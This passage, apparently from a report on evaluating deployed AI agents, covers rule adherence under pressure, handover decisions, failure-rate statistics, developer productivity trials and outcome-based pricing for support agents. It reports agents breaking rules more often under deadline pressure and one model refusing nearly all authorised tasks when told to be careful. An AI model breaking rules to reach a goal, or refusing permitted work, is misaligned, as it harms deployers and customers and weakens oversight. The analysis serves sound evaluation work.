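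The experiment used tasks with no permitted solution, such as reaching a distant city by morning without flying, where the right response is to refuse and explain. Under high pressure, adherence to the rules fell in all five models tested, from 0.71 to 0.55 for GPT-4o and from 0.69 to 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Goal success rose from 0.61 to 0.69 for GPT-4o but fell from 0.66 to 0.59 for Gemini. Because justified refusals also count toward goal success, GPT-4o's increase is weak evidence that breaking rules helps agents reach their goals.

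Repeating the rules in the instructions or asking the agent to review its own plan barely changed the drop in adherence. Hiding signs of urgency from the part of the system that plans the work reduced Gemini's drop from 0.22 to 0.13, but GPT-4o's only from 0.17 to 0.15. The models are old and the results lack margins of error, so the direction of the effects is more credible than their size.

### When an agent should stop

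Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give three reasons for an agent to pause before acting. If information is missing, the agent should ask for the specific detail. If it can't confirm the current state, it should make one limited check. If the next step is binding and unapproved, it should state exactly what it is about to do and ask for approval. If these steps don't resolve the problem, the agent should hand the task over. The refund agent might need to ask for an order number, check whether a payment went through before sending it again, or get approval for an unusually large refund.

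They claim that common measures discourage such pauses. A test that inspects only the final database gives a lucky guess the same credit as a verified answer. A careful agent can lose credit by exceeding a limit on the number of steps. In live use, extra questions lengthen conversations and can reduce the completion rate. These effects follow from the scoring rules, but the researchers did not measure how much the rules change what agents learn to do. In some tests, though, an agent can question a simulated customer and still succeed.

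The scoring rule can be corrected. Give an agent 1 point for a correct refund, 0 for a handover and −c for a wrong refund. If it is right with probability p, going ahead is worth p − c(1 − p), which is positive when

p > c/(1 + c).

With no penalty for errors, c is 0 and guessing always beats stopping. At the shop's prices, a correct refund saves $6 and a wrong one costs $44 more than a handover, so c is 44/6, or about 7.3. The agent then has to be at least 88% sure that a refund is correct before issuing it, which matches the earlier 12% limit on the chance of a wrong refund. A vendor whose agent is judged on this score has the same reason as the shop to want the agent to stop when it is less sure.

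Agents also need to use opportunities to ask questions. In the restricted-information test by Ma and colleagues, the agents with access to the records could send a question back in all 90 runs, but they did so in six, and never to find out what the employee was allowed to see.

### Missed and needless handovers

An agent can make two kinds of mistake about stopping. In a missed handover or question, it goes ahead when it should have stopped, and in a needless one, it stops when it had everything it needed. Each has its own rate:

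missed rate = (cases where it wrongly went ahead) / (cases where it should have stopped)

needless rate = (cases where it wrongly stopped) / (cases where it should have gone ahead).

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested agents on simulated personnel and server tasks with no special instructions, with written instructions to be careful, and with software that checked each action before it took effect. The table converts some of their results into missed and needless stops. The last column applies these results to 1,000 refund requests, 100 of which need a person, assuming that each missed stop costs $50 and each needless stop costs $6.

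| Model | Safeguard | Missed | Needless | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 49% | 8% | $2,900 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Software checks | 13% | 25% | $2,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | 32% | 29% | $3,200 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Software checks | 10% | 17% | $1,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 38% | 71% | $5,700 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Written instructions | 24% | 92% | $6,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software checks | 10% | 21% | $1,600 |

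Written instructions made Claude Opus 4.6 miss fewer stops but increased the total cost, because it also refused nearly all the authorised tasks. Even with software checks, there would be 10 missed stops (10%) and about 188 needless ones (21%). Only about a third of the cases reaching staff would need their attention, and staff who keep getting needless cases may start approving them without looking.

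The needless rates are uncertain because only 24 of the 144 scenarios were safe; the rest were hazardous. For an agent that completed 19 of the 24, the 95% interval for its completion rate is about 60% to 91%. The needless rates also include any safe task that the agent failed for another reason. All 144 scenarios are variations on 24 originals, so they provide less evidence than 144 unrelated cases would.

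A third measure is how often an agent names the missing condition when it stops. Without special instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 96% of its stops and Llama 3.1 8B in 49%, according to a model judge. Staff can act faster on "the customer's name matches two orders" than on "I can't help with this."

In live use, the staff who receive a handover can record whether it was needed. Missed handovers are harder to find because they are among the cases the agent closed, so someone has to review a sample of those cases. If the prices are about right, pricing both unnecessary and missed handovers, as in the table, removes a vendor's reason to have its agent hand everything over or guess.

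### Failures too rare for a test to find

Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules on ODCV-Bench, but Li and colleagues calculate that its true violation rate could still be as high as 8.8% of scenarios, the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval. If an agent breaks a rule in a share p of scenarios, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ, and 8.8% is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5% when n is 40. A one-sided 95% limit, like the 2.3% given earlier for 130 clean runs, sets the chance at 5% instead, which gives 7.2%. The calculation counts 40 scenarios rather than 80 runs because two versions of the same scenario aren't independent.

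The same formula gives the number of cases a tester needs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small.

| True failure rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance of seeing one in 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.4% |

These figures assume that the tester recognises every failure. If a judge catches only half of them, the tester needs twice as many cases. Observing a single failure leaves the rate very uncertain. If one occurs in 3,000 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 118,000 to 1 in 540. Comparing two versions of an agent takes many cases even when failures are fairly common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 3% to 1.5%, a tester needs about 1,500 cases for each version.

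Testers can find rare failures sooner by concentrating on the situations that provoke them. Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 20% of cases where a target conflicts with the policy, and one request in 200 involves such a conflict. Its overall violation rate is then 1 in 1,000. Testers would probably see no violations in 40 ordinary requests, but would almost certainly see at least one in 40 requests that involve the conflict. To convert the 20% back into an overall rate, the shop has to know how often these conflicts occur among its own customers, which it can't learn from a benchmark.

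Limiting the damage from the rarest and most expensive failures may be more practical than estimating how often they happen. If the payment software blocks any refund that would take a customer's total above $40 in a quarter, the shop can lose at most $40 per customer each quarter to wrong refunds, however often the agent makes mistakes.

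## Field comparisons: does more activity mean more value?

A cap on refunds limits the shop's losses, but it doesn't show whether the agent is worth having. The earlier calculation put the full cost at $3.92 a request with the agent and $6 without it. The $6 was an assumption about what would have happened if the shop had never bought the agent. Staff might have become faster, or customers might have found the answer on the website. For any request, the shop can observe the outcome with the agent or without it, but never both.

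A before-and-after study uses the past as a substitute for the missing half. Suppose the shop's German desk starts using the agent, and the number of requests it solves per staff hour rises from 10 to 15. Over the same months, the French desk, which has no agent, goes from 10 to 12 because the shop has simplified its refund rules everywhere (invented figures again). Subtracting one change from the other gives

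(15 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 3,

compared with 5 for the German desk alone. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It is correct only if the German desk would also have gained 2 without the agent. In a staggered rollout, people or teams start at different times, so those who haven't started yet can serve as the comparison for those who have.

A randomised trial needs a weaker assumption. If the shop assigns each new customer at random to the agent or to staff, the two groups should differ only by chance in everything else. The agent's group has to include the cases it hands over, or the trial would compare the agent's easy cases with all of the staff group's cases. Detecting a small effect takes many customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 42% in the share who buy again, the shop would need about 9,500 customers in each group.

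### Measured time and believed time

In early 2025, METR (2025) ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks in advance, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

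The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is now a historical result. METR considered the developers' poor estimates a much more robust finding than the slowdown. A deployer that had surveyed these developers would have recorded a speedup even though their measured times showed they were slower.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, completion time fell by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% fall to a 9% rise) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% fall to a 9% rise), but both intervals include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it regards these data as very weak evidence of how much.

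The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective.

If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, a study can miss much of the gain. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other half, for an average of 27.5%. If the developer withholds four in five of the second kind, the average over the submitted tasks is only 12.5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 20% speed-up after adjusting for missing tasks and developers. The estimate deliberately uses values that favour AI,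 so it is a scenario rather than a best guess.

The time records were unreliable too. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Some also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, which comparing hours would not measure.

A refund desk has some advantages here. Customers don't know in advance which requests would suit the agent, so they can't keep those requests out of the trial, although some may insist on speaking to a person. The shop can also measure staff time without including minutes when only the agent is working.

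Even accurate times don't measure value. Salman and colleagues point out that workers may move towards tasks that AI speeds up. A developer who uses an agent to write a ten-hour report in one hour saves nine hours only if someone would have written the report anyway. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a May 2026 survey, but warned that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

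### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineering productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and Claude Code, mainly directing the tools themselves.

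By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. How much of that increase is due to AI depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| April 2026 with early 2025 | 109% |
| Each developer before and after starting to use AI, at April 2026 levels of use | 72% |
| The same, allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month | 46% |
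| Average over all months of use, compared only with developers who had not yet started | 14% or 18%, depending on the method |

He and colleagues take 46% as their main estimate, but the same records also yield estimates of 14% and 109%, so a sceptic or a vendor could quote whichever figure suits their case. The estimates in the last row are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods attribute the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 to the time period instead of to AI, and so understate a gain that grows with use. That is plausible, but nobody assigned the tools at random, and productive developers may simply use AI more.

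Most of the evidence suggests that developers did not split their work into smaller pieces to raise the measure, which the company had announced as a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain followed each developer's own adoption of AI, with little change when the company announced the target. Longer pull requests don't prove that developers accomplished more, however, because coding agents tend to write wordier code.

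The usual signs of quality barely moved. The share of pull requests that were merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes didn't rise. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But both figures depend on somebody examining the code, and people were examining less of it:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
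| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half. A steady reversal rate could mean that the code was as good as before, or that more of its faults were silent failures. The study has no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, so it can't show which is true.

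The target also didn't account for cost. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. If the extra spending produced all the extra pull requests, each cost roughly $45 in tokens, not including the time of authors and reviewers. The company's measure counted merged pull requests but not faults found in review. Anyone trying to help the company reach its target therefore had a reason to approve quickly, although the study doesn't test whether this is why comments became rarer.

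### From code to customers

A merged pull request is still an output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later stages of development in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because a current non-adopter might be using AI privately.

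The study distinguishes three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a whole task and return a pull request, which a person still has to review. This table shows the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of the developer's earlier level. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a version packaged for use.

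| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – |

Adding across each row gives the headline figures of about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These totals combine different groups of developers, since the autocomplete results come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent results from people who adopted agents in 2025. The autonomous agents couldn't publish releases, so they add nothing to the total for releases.

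The percentages also give every developer equal weight. In an example adapted from the paper, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, so a firm whose developers are already very active should expect a gain much smaller than 180%.

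Demirer and colleagues explain the fading gain with a model in which each stage combines material from the previous stage with human work. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by A, and the human work stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[θAᵖ + (1 − θ)]^(1/p).

Here θ is how strongly the next stage responds to a small increase in material, and p reflects how well extra material can replace human work. The researchers chose θ = 0.75 and p = −3 because these values best fit the autocomplete results. With them, the model turns autocomplete's 228% gain in lines (A = 3.28) into a 54% gain in files, close to the observed 51%. This match doesn't confirm the model, since the values were chosen to fit the same results. Under the model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by only 59%. Supervised agents exceed this limit by a wide margin, which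 the researchers attribute to the agents' help at later stages.

Demirer advises firms to move people from writing code to the later stages that delay the work, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan's account of the research. The review queue in the study by He and colleagues is one such bottleneck. That company got around it by having software do more of the reviewing, so its count of merged pull requests kept rising.

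The small rise in releases may have causes other than human bottlenecks. A team that publishes a new version every month will publish twelve a year however much work goes into each. For Claude Code, the release figures also cover only 2,800 of the 17,346 adopters in the commit analysis, because the method requires developers to have made a release before adopting the tool. If these were among the more active developers, their gains would probably have been smaller at every stage. Results also varied by tool, with releases rising by 29% among Claude Code adopters but hardly at all among users of GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex.

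Demirer and colleagues examined app store data to see whether people used the extra software. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise either.

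The new apps may be worse, or users may have no more time or attention to give them. Some may need longer than three months to find an audience. The store figures have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence about AI than the developer results. They also leave out software that firms write for their own use, such as a better screen for the refund desk. The value of that software would appear in the firm's accounts rather than in downloads.

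### Agents that work alone

Most of the gains above come from people who direct an agent and correct its work. Even the autonomous coding agents pass their pull requests to a person, so these studies can't show what a deployer would get by giving an agent the whole job.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tests this with 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. An agent receives the original brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The best agent at launch, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this score is only a historical baseline.

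The freelancer's work shows what the client would have had without the agent, a comparison most benchmarks lack. The projects cost an average of about $630. If a client tried an agent first and hired the freelancer whenever it failed, a 2.5% success rate would save an average of about $16 per project. That is worthwhile only if running the agent and checking its work cost less than $16 per project, and the limit would be lower if the agent succeeded mainly on the cheaper projects. At a 50% success rate, the limit would be $315. The pass rate counts a flawed draft as a failure even if a freelancer could finish it quickly, so it may understate the agent's value to someone who works alongside it.

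## Contracts and bills: what counts as a paid outcome

A client who tries an agent on a freelance project usually pays for the run even if the work is useless. Under outcome-based pricing, the vendor charges only when an attempt counts as achieving a defined result, and covers the cost of the other attempts. This pricing is most developed in customer service, where several vendors charge $0.50 to $2 per "resolution", a conversation that counts as solved under the vendor's own rule. The rules differ mainly in how they treat customers who leave without saying whether the answer helped.

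### How four vendors count a resolution

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves by chat or email. Intercom calls the resolution confirmed if the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "That helped", and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. It charges the same for both. The deployer pays at most once per conversation, and Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. Under Fin's terms for shops that run it inside another company's help-desk software, 24 hours of silence counts as an assumed resolution.

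The deployer pays nothing when Fin only returns a greeting, when the customer ignores a clarifying question, or when a technical error stops Fin partway through a task. The deployer also pays nothing when Fin detects frustration and hands the conversation over, but pays $0.99 if a frustrated customer leaves after an answer.

Intercom also doesn't normally charge when a customer asks for a person. But if the deployer has Fin collect information before transferring the customer, and the customer asks for a person and then stops replying, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Intercom charges $1.99 for a phone call once the caller has received an answer and the line disconnects for any reason, unless the caller asked for a person.

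Intercom also charges for some handovers. A deployer can write a procedure, a set of steps for Fin to follow, that ends by passing the case to staff, and Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin completes the procedure. A handover that follows from an account-wide rule is free. The refund shop would therefore pay for each handover if it wrote "send refunds over $100 to a manager" into its refund procedure, but not if it put the same sentence in its account-wide rules.

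After a conversation has gone 72 hours without a reply, Zendesk has a language model read it and decide whether the agent satisfied the customer's request. Under the tiers Zendesk introduced on 18 May 2026, a conversation that passes is a "verified resolution" and counts against the deployer's allowance. If the customer asked for nothing more but the model didn't find that the agent had solved the problem, the conversation is a "contained resolution" and doesn't count. Zendesk also doesn't count an "assisted escalation", in which the agent gathers details or confirms the customer's identity before a person finishes the job.

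HubSpot's rule depends on who starts the handover. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, a conversation counts as resolved if the agent has shared a source or performed an action and the visitor doesn't ask for a person or trigger a handover rule within 72 hours of their last message. Assigning a member of staff to the conversation doesn't stop the charge. Read literally, the rule also allows a charge when the agent gives up after sharing a help article. Complaints and requests for a person made after the 72 hours don't change the result. If a customer replies to an email thread on the fourth day and the conversation counts as resolved again, the deployer pays twice, whereas with Fin the customer's return would have cancelled the earlier charge.

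Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Agentforce Help Agent, which went on sale in July 2026. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the formal definition of a resolution, supplied by a Salesforce executive. The conversation must have at least two turns, the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative, and the customer must either finish without asking for a person or leave explicitly positive feedback. Salesforce's announcement promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". But the executive confirmed that a conversation counts as resolved if the customer closes the tab without comment, because the company can't see why they left.

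| Vendor | Fee | Silence before a conversation counts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | $0.99 | 24 hours, in other firms' help-desk software | The customer's return cancels the charge |
| Zendesk | Drawn from an allowance | 72 hours | A language model checks the conversation |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | 72 hours | Later complaints change nothing |
| Salesforce | $2 | 2 hours in chat, 10 minutes by phone | The charge follows from the rule, with no further check |

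Salesforce now sells resolutions under two of these definitions. It completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, formerly Intercom, on 10 September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*).

### One month's work, three bills

Suppose a vendor charges the refund shop $0.99 per paid outcome. As before, the agent solves 700 of 1,000 requests, hands over 180, gives 90 customers a wrong answer and pays 30 wrong refunds. If a customer's silence counts as a paid outcome, the vendor bills for all 820 requests that the agent didn't hand over.

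Suppose a checking model reads the silent conversations and rejects 60 of the 90 wrong answers and nothing else. It passes the wrong refunds because it is given only the text, in which a customer asks for money, receives it and leaves happy. Finally, suppose the contract counts only customers who say they are satisfied, and 210 of the 700 with a correct answer say so.

| Rule | Conversations billed | Bill | Failures billed | Correct cases not billed |
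|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts | 820 | $811.80 | 120 | 0 |
| A model checks the silent cases | 760 | $752.40 | 60 | 0 |
| Only stated satisfaction counts | 210 | $207.90 | 0 | 490 |

The agent does the same work in all three cases. To earn $811.80 under the strictest rule, the vendor would have to charge $3.87 per outcome instead of $0.99, so the price of a resolution means little without the definition of a resolution. Descriptions of the same product also differ. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a case study from the company that handles Intercom's billing, describes Intercom as charging for Fin only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. A shop that relied on that description would budget $207.90 but, under Intercom's current rules, receive a bill for about four times as much.

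Definitions also affect the success rates that vendors advertise. Fin's maker claims that Fin resolves an average of 76% of queries without a human, according to Dina. Because that figure can include assumed resolutions, it is more comparable to the refund agent's 82% than to its 70%.

Under the silence rule, the shop pays only $118.80 for the 120 failures, but fixing them costs $2,040 at the earlier prices. The main danger of a loose definition of a paid outcome is what it encourages the vendor to do.

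### What each side gains

In the earlier case, the vendor tells the agent to guess instead of handing over, which raises the shop's full cost by $960. If a customer's silence counts as a paid outcome, the vendor can bill all 180 guesses and its income rises by $178.20. The increase is $118.80 if the checking model rejects 60 of the guesses, and $17.82 if only the 18 customers who say they are satisfied count. The checking model therefore reduces the vendor's incentive to guess by a third.

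One way to remove a vendor's incentive to avoid planned handovers is to pay as much for them as for resolutions. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains why the company began charging for configured handovers in March 2026. Deployers were using Fin for transaction disputes and subscription changes, where their own policies required a person to confirm the result, and Intercom earned nothing for the work Fin had done before the handover. But when handovers are charged for, the deployer pays for both the agent and the employee, and the vendor still earns nothing from unplanned handovers, which happen when the agent's confidence is unexpectedly low.

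The change can also raise a buyer's bill while the price stays at $0.99. If the refund shop had written all 180 handovers into procedures, its bill would have risen by 22%, from $811.80 to $990. Mansfield, who advises software buyers, recommends negotiating volume discounts and price protection, during the contract and at renewal. A buyer should ask for the same protection against changes in the definition of a paid outcome.

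Billing rules based on customer satisfaction can reward a refund agent's mistakes. A customer who is correctly refused may leave negative feedback, in which case Salesforce charges nothing, while a wrong refund will usually earn the fee. Over many conversations, this gives the vendor a financial reason to prefer an agent that is generous with refunds.

A flat fee also makes easy cases the most profitable. Answering "Where is my parcel?" costs the vendor little but earns as much as resolving a disputed refund that takes twenty calls to the model. Intercom charges $0.99 when a shopper asks Fin for running shoes under $100, looks at its suggestions and shows no dissatisfaction, though a search box might have served that shopper as well. Zendesk says its tiers are meant to keep deployers from overpaying for straightforward tasks, but its model checks whether a request was satisfied, and an easy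 answer can pass that check.

Vendors that are paid when a customer goes silent also gain when customers find it hard to complain or to reach a person. The published rules don't show that any vendor deliberately makes either one hard, and a vendor that did could lose the contract. Fin hands frustrated customers over to a person, even though Intercom gives up a possible fee each time.

Deployers can also gain from exploiting billing rules. If a staff reply cancels the charge, a shop could have someone send a message in every conversation the agent has already resolved. If only stated satisfaction counts, the shop could save money by hiding the feedback button. It could also dispute good work by pointing to customers who disliked a correct refusal. Vendors therefore have legitimate reasons to resist letting clients alone decide what counts.

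### A dispute over assumed resolutions

In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's user forum, bosbeest (2025) described four weeks in which Fin took part in 40 support tickets. Intercom's software marked 16 of them as resolved by Fin, but bosbeest judged that Fin hadn't solved nine of those. The post puts the true resolution rate at 12.5%, although the remaining seven tickets are 17.5% of the 40.

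One customer made this count from its own tickets, and nobody else checked it. Even if the 16 tickets were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of false resolutions would run from about 30% to 80%. The count is good evidence that assumed resolutions can be badly wrong at one company, but not that they are wrong this often elsewhere.

Intercom and bosbeest then argued about what the rule was. At an event on 21 May 2025, Intercom had announced that it would not charge for a conversation if staff replied after Fin's answer. A week later, it told bosbeest that this was a mistake and that only the customer's own request for more help would prevent the charge. When bosbeest objected that the promise had appeared on a large slide beside the chief product officer, Intercom apologised and said it was considering changes to how it measures resolutions.

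More than a year later, the rule is much the same. Intercom still charges when a member of staff joins or closes the conversation, if Fin has given an answer and the customer hasn't asked for more help. For bosbeest, who at first believed the billing problem was solved, the worse effect was that staff couldn't remove the "resolved by Fin" label, which made the shop's own performance reports useless to them.

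### Who controls the definition and the evidence

Each of these vendors writes its own definition of a paid outcome. In TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game*, journalist Don Fluckinger complains that this makes offers almost impossible to compare. In the same article, analyst Rebecca Wettemann argues that outcome-based pricing will stay problematic until AI monitoring improves. Salesforce replies that "There's no precise answer" and that vendors are still working out the pricing model with their customers.

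Vendors also run the checks. Atlassian's *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions* sets a price of $1.00 per resolution and requires both a complete answer and a favourable verdict from "the system's LLM". TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reports Zendesk's claim that its own evaluation model verifies every resolution independently. The model may be separate from the agent, but the same company owns both and earns more when the model is lenient. If the refund agent's checking model rejected 30 wrong answers instead of 60, the vendor would earn another $29.70. If the model were too strict and also rejected 5% of the correct answers, the vendor would lose $34.65. The deployer needs to know both error rates, as with any model judge, but none of the vendors' counting rules gives them.

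A check is still better than none, and Zendesk's has become stricter. Under its August 2024 pricing rules, a model confirmed that a chatbot's reply was relevant, which is a lower standard than solving the problem. Some automatic email replies counted if nobody answered for 72 hours. A later rule, which predates the May 2026 tiers, exempted conversations that failed and required the customer's request to be satisfactorily resolved.

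Deployers can now see more of what they pay for. Intercom lets them open the conversations behind each type of outcome. Since 4 March 2026, Zendesk has let them list the resolutions that counted toward their usage, with the date and type of automation, although some entries have no ticket attached. Salesforce told Martin that it can settle disputes with session counts and full transcripts. Those records can show whether Salesforce followed its rule, but not whether the customer was helped.

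The refund shop has the missing evidence in its own records. Its order database shows which refunds were due, and its phone and bank records show which "resolved" customers complained elsewhere. Each month it could check a random sample of 100 billed conversations against these records. If 15 were failures, the share of bad charges would be between 9% and 24%. Checking every conversation would be more precise but may cost more than it is worth.

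### The case for paying by outcome

Despite these flaws, even the silence rule can give a vendor a better incentive than a flat monthly fee. In the earlier example, a better model produced ten more correct decisions per hundred requests and cost $4 more in computing. Suppose six of those ten requests would otherwise have ended in free handovers, in line with the refund agent's usual mix of failures. The vendor then bills for six more conversations, worth $5.94, which more than covers the $4, whereas under a flat fee it would spend the $4 and earn nothing extra.

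The vendor is also the party best able to prevent many failures. It chooses the model, designs the software and sees mistakes from thousands of deployers, while a single shop can do little beyond improving its instructions and help articles. The vendor can also have a financial reason to fix the agent. Salesforce pays for computing in every conversation, including those it can't bill, and Peter Chittum of Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company, concludes that the pricing is viable only if computing costs stay low and the success rate stays high. Intercom reported in March 2026 that Fin's average resolution rate had risen every month to reach 67%, though Intercom's income depends on the same rule that it uses to count resolutions.

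Buyers can also benefit directly. In April 2026, HubSpot switched from charging $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. At the 65% resolution rate it claims, the bill for 1,000 conversations falls from $1,000 to $325. Even if HubSpot counted every conversation as resolved, the bill would be $500, so a deployer with the same number of conversations pays less either way. Part of the saving comes from the lower rate rather than from excluding unresolved conversations.

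What the vendor puts at risk, however, is only its fee. When the refund agent pays a wrong refund and the shop discovers it, cancelling the charge returns $0.99 of a $50 loss. The counting rules of the five vendors described here decide only whether the deployer owes a fee, and include no payment for the damage. Xu and colleagues give a condition for closing this gap in their OutcomeShare contract:

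p × F = D,

where p is the chance that an audit catches a defect, F is the fine and D is the damage. They apply it to employees who approve faulty work, but the same reasoning fits a vendor. If the shop checks one refund in ten, the fine for a wrong one would have to be $500 to make the vendor's expected loss equal to the $50 of damage. Few vendors would accept that for a $0.99 fee, and the shop would gain from every error it could pin on them. A more realistic contract might combine a smaller fine with more frequent checks and a cap on the total.

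### How common it is

Outcome-based pricing gets more attention than use. The consultancy AlixPartners examined 65 large software companies and AI competitors and found that four had fully adopted it, all in customer service or similar work. It also classified the companies by who bears the risk that the product doesn't perform:

| Who bears the performance risk | Companies |
|---|---|
| The customer | 53 |
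| Shared | 8 |
| The vendor | 4 |

Seven of the nine companies with annual revenue above $5 billion leave the risk with the customer. Most vendors that accept it have revenue under $1 billion. Even these vendors bear only part of the risk if the contract counts silence as success. The refund agent's vendor would lose its fee on 180 of the 300 failures and collect it on the other 120.

Another consultancy, Bain, looked at AI-native companies and established software firms that are adding a charge for AI. It found that about 10% charge for outcomes, 55% for outputs and 35% for effort, such as tokens. Bain treats a charge as one for outputs rather than outcomes if the vendor gets paid whether or not the output creates value. By that test, some advertised outcomes are outputs. For example, HubSpot describes its $1.00 charge for each sales lead its agent recommends as outcome-based, but Bain gives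 a recommended lead as an example of an output.

Under most AI pricing, customers also pay for capacity they may not use. Bain found that about four in five vendors sell a fixed amount with no refund for the unused part. Outcome-based contracts can work the same way. The basic plan for using Fin with another company's help desk costs $49 a month and includes 50 resolutions, so a shop that needs only five pays $9.80 for each.

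Both consultancies say outcome-based deals are concentrated in customer service because the result is easy to measure. AlixPartners calls it binary because a ticket either closes or doesn't, but bosbeest complained about tickets that closed without Fin solving anything. A stronger reason is that buyers know what they would pay a person to do the same work, so the refund shop can compare a $0.99 charge with $6 of staff time. In software engineering or marketing, it is harder to agree on what the agent contributed. Bain adds that outcome-based deals take a long time to negotiate and are hard to bill at scale, and it expects them to remain a fairly narrow practice for several years.

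Outcome-based pricing is spreading to model developers. In 2026, OpenAI began giving some major customers the option to pay only when its AI completes tasks such as customer support conversations, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen warn that if a few providers come to dominate the market, only buyers powerful enough to set their own terms may be able to negotiate such contracts. In customer service, small firms can already pay a list price per outcome, but they have to accept the vendor's definition of an outcome.

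## Surveys, usage logs and incident reports

Billing records cover only the conversations a vendor charges for, and most agents aren't priced by outcome. To learn how organisations judge their agents in daily use, researchers survey the people who build and buy them, analyse usage logs, and collect incident reports. This evidence comes from real work, but the companies that supply it usually have a stake in what it shows.

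### What developers check

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip any question, so the numbers behind each result vary:

| Finding | Share | Based on |
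|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity is a reason for using the agent | 80% | 66 survey responses |
| Lower risk is a reason for using it | 12% | 66 survey responses |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| People check the agent's work | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| A model judge checks it | 52% | 31 survey responses |
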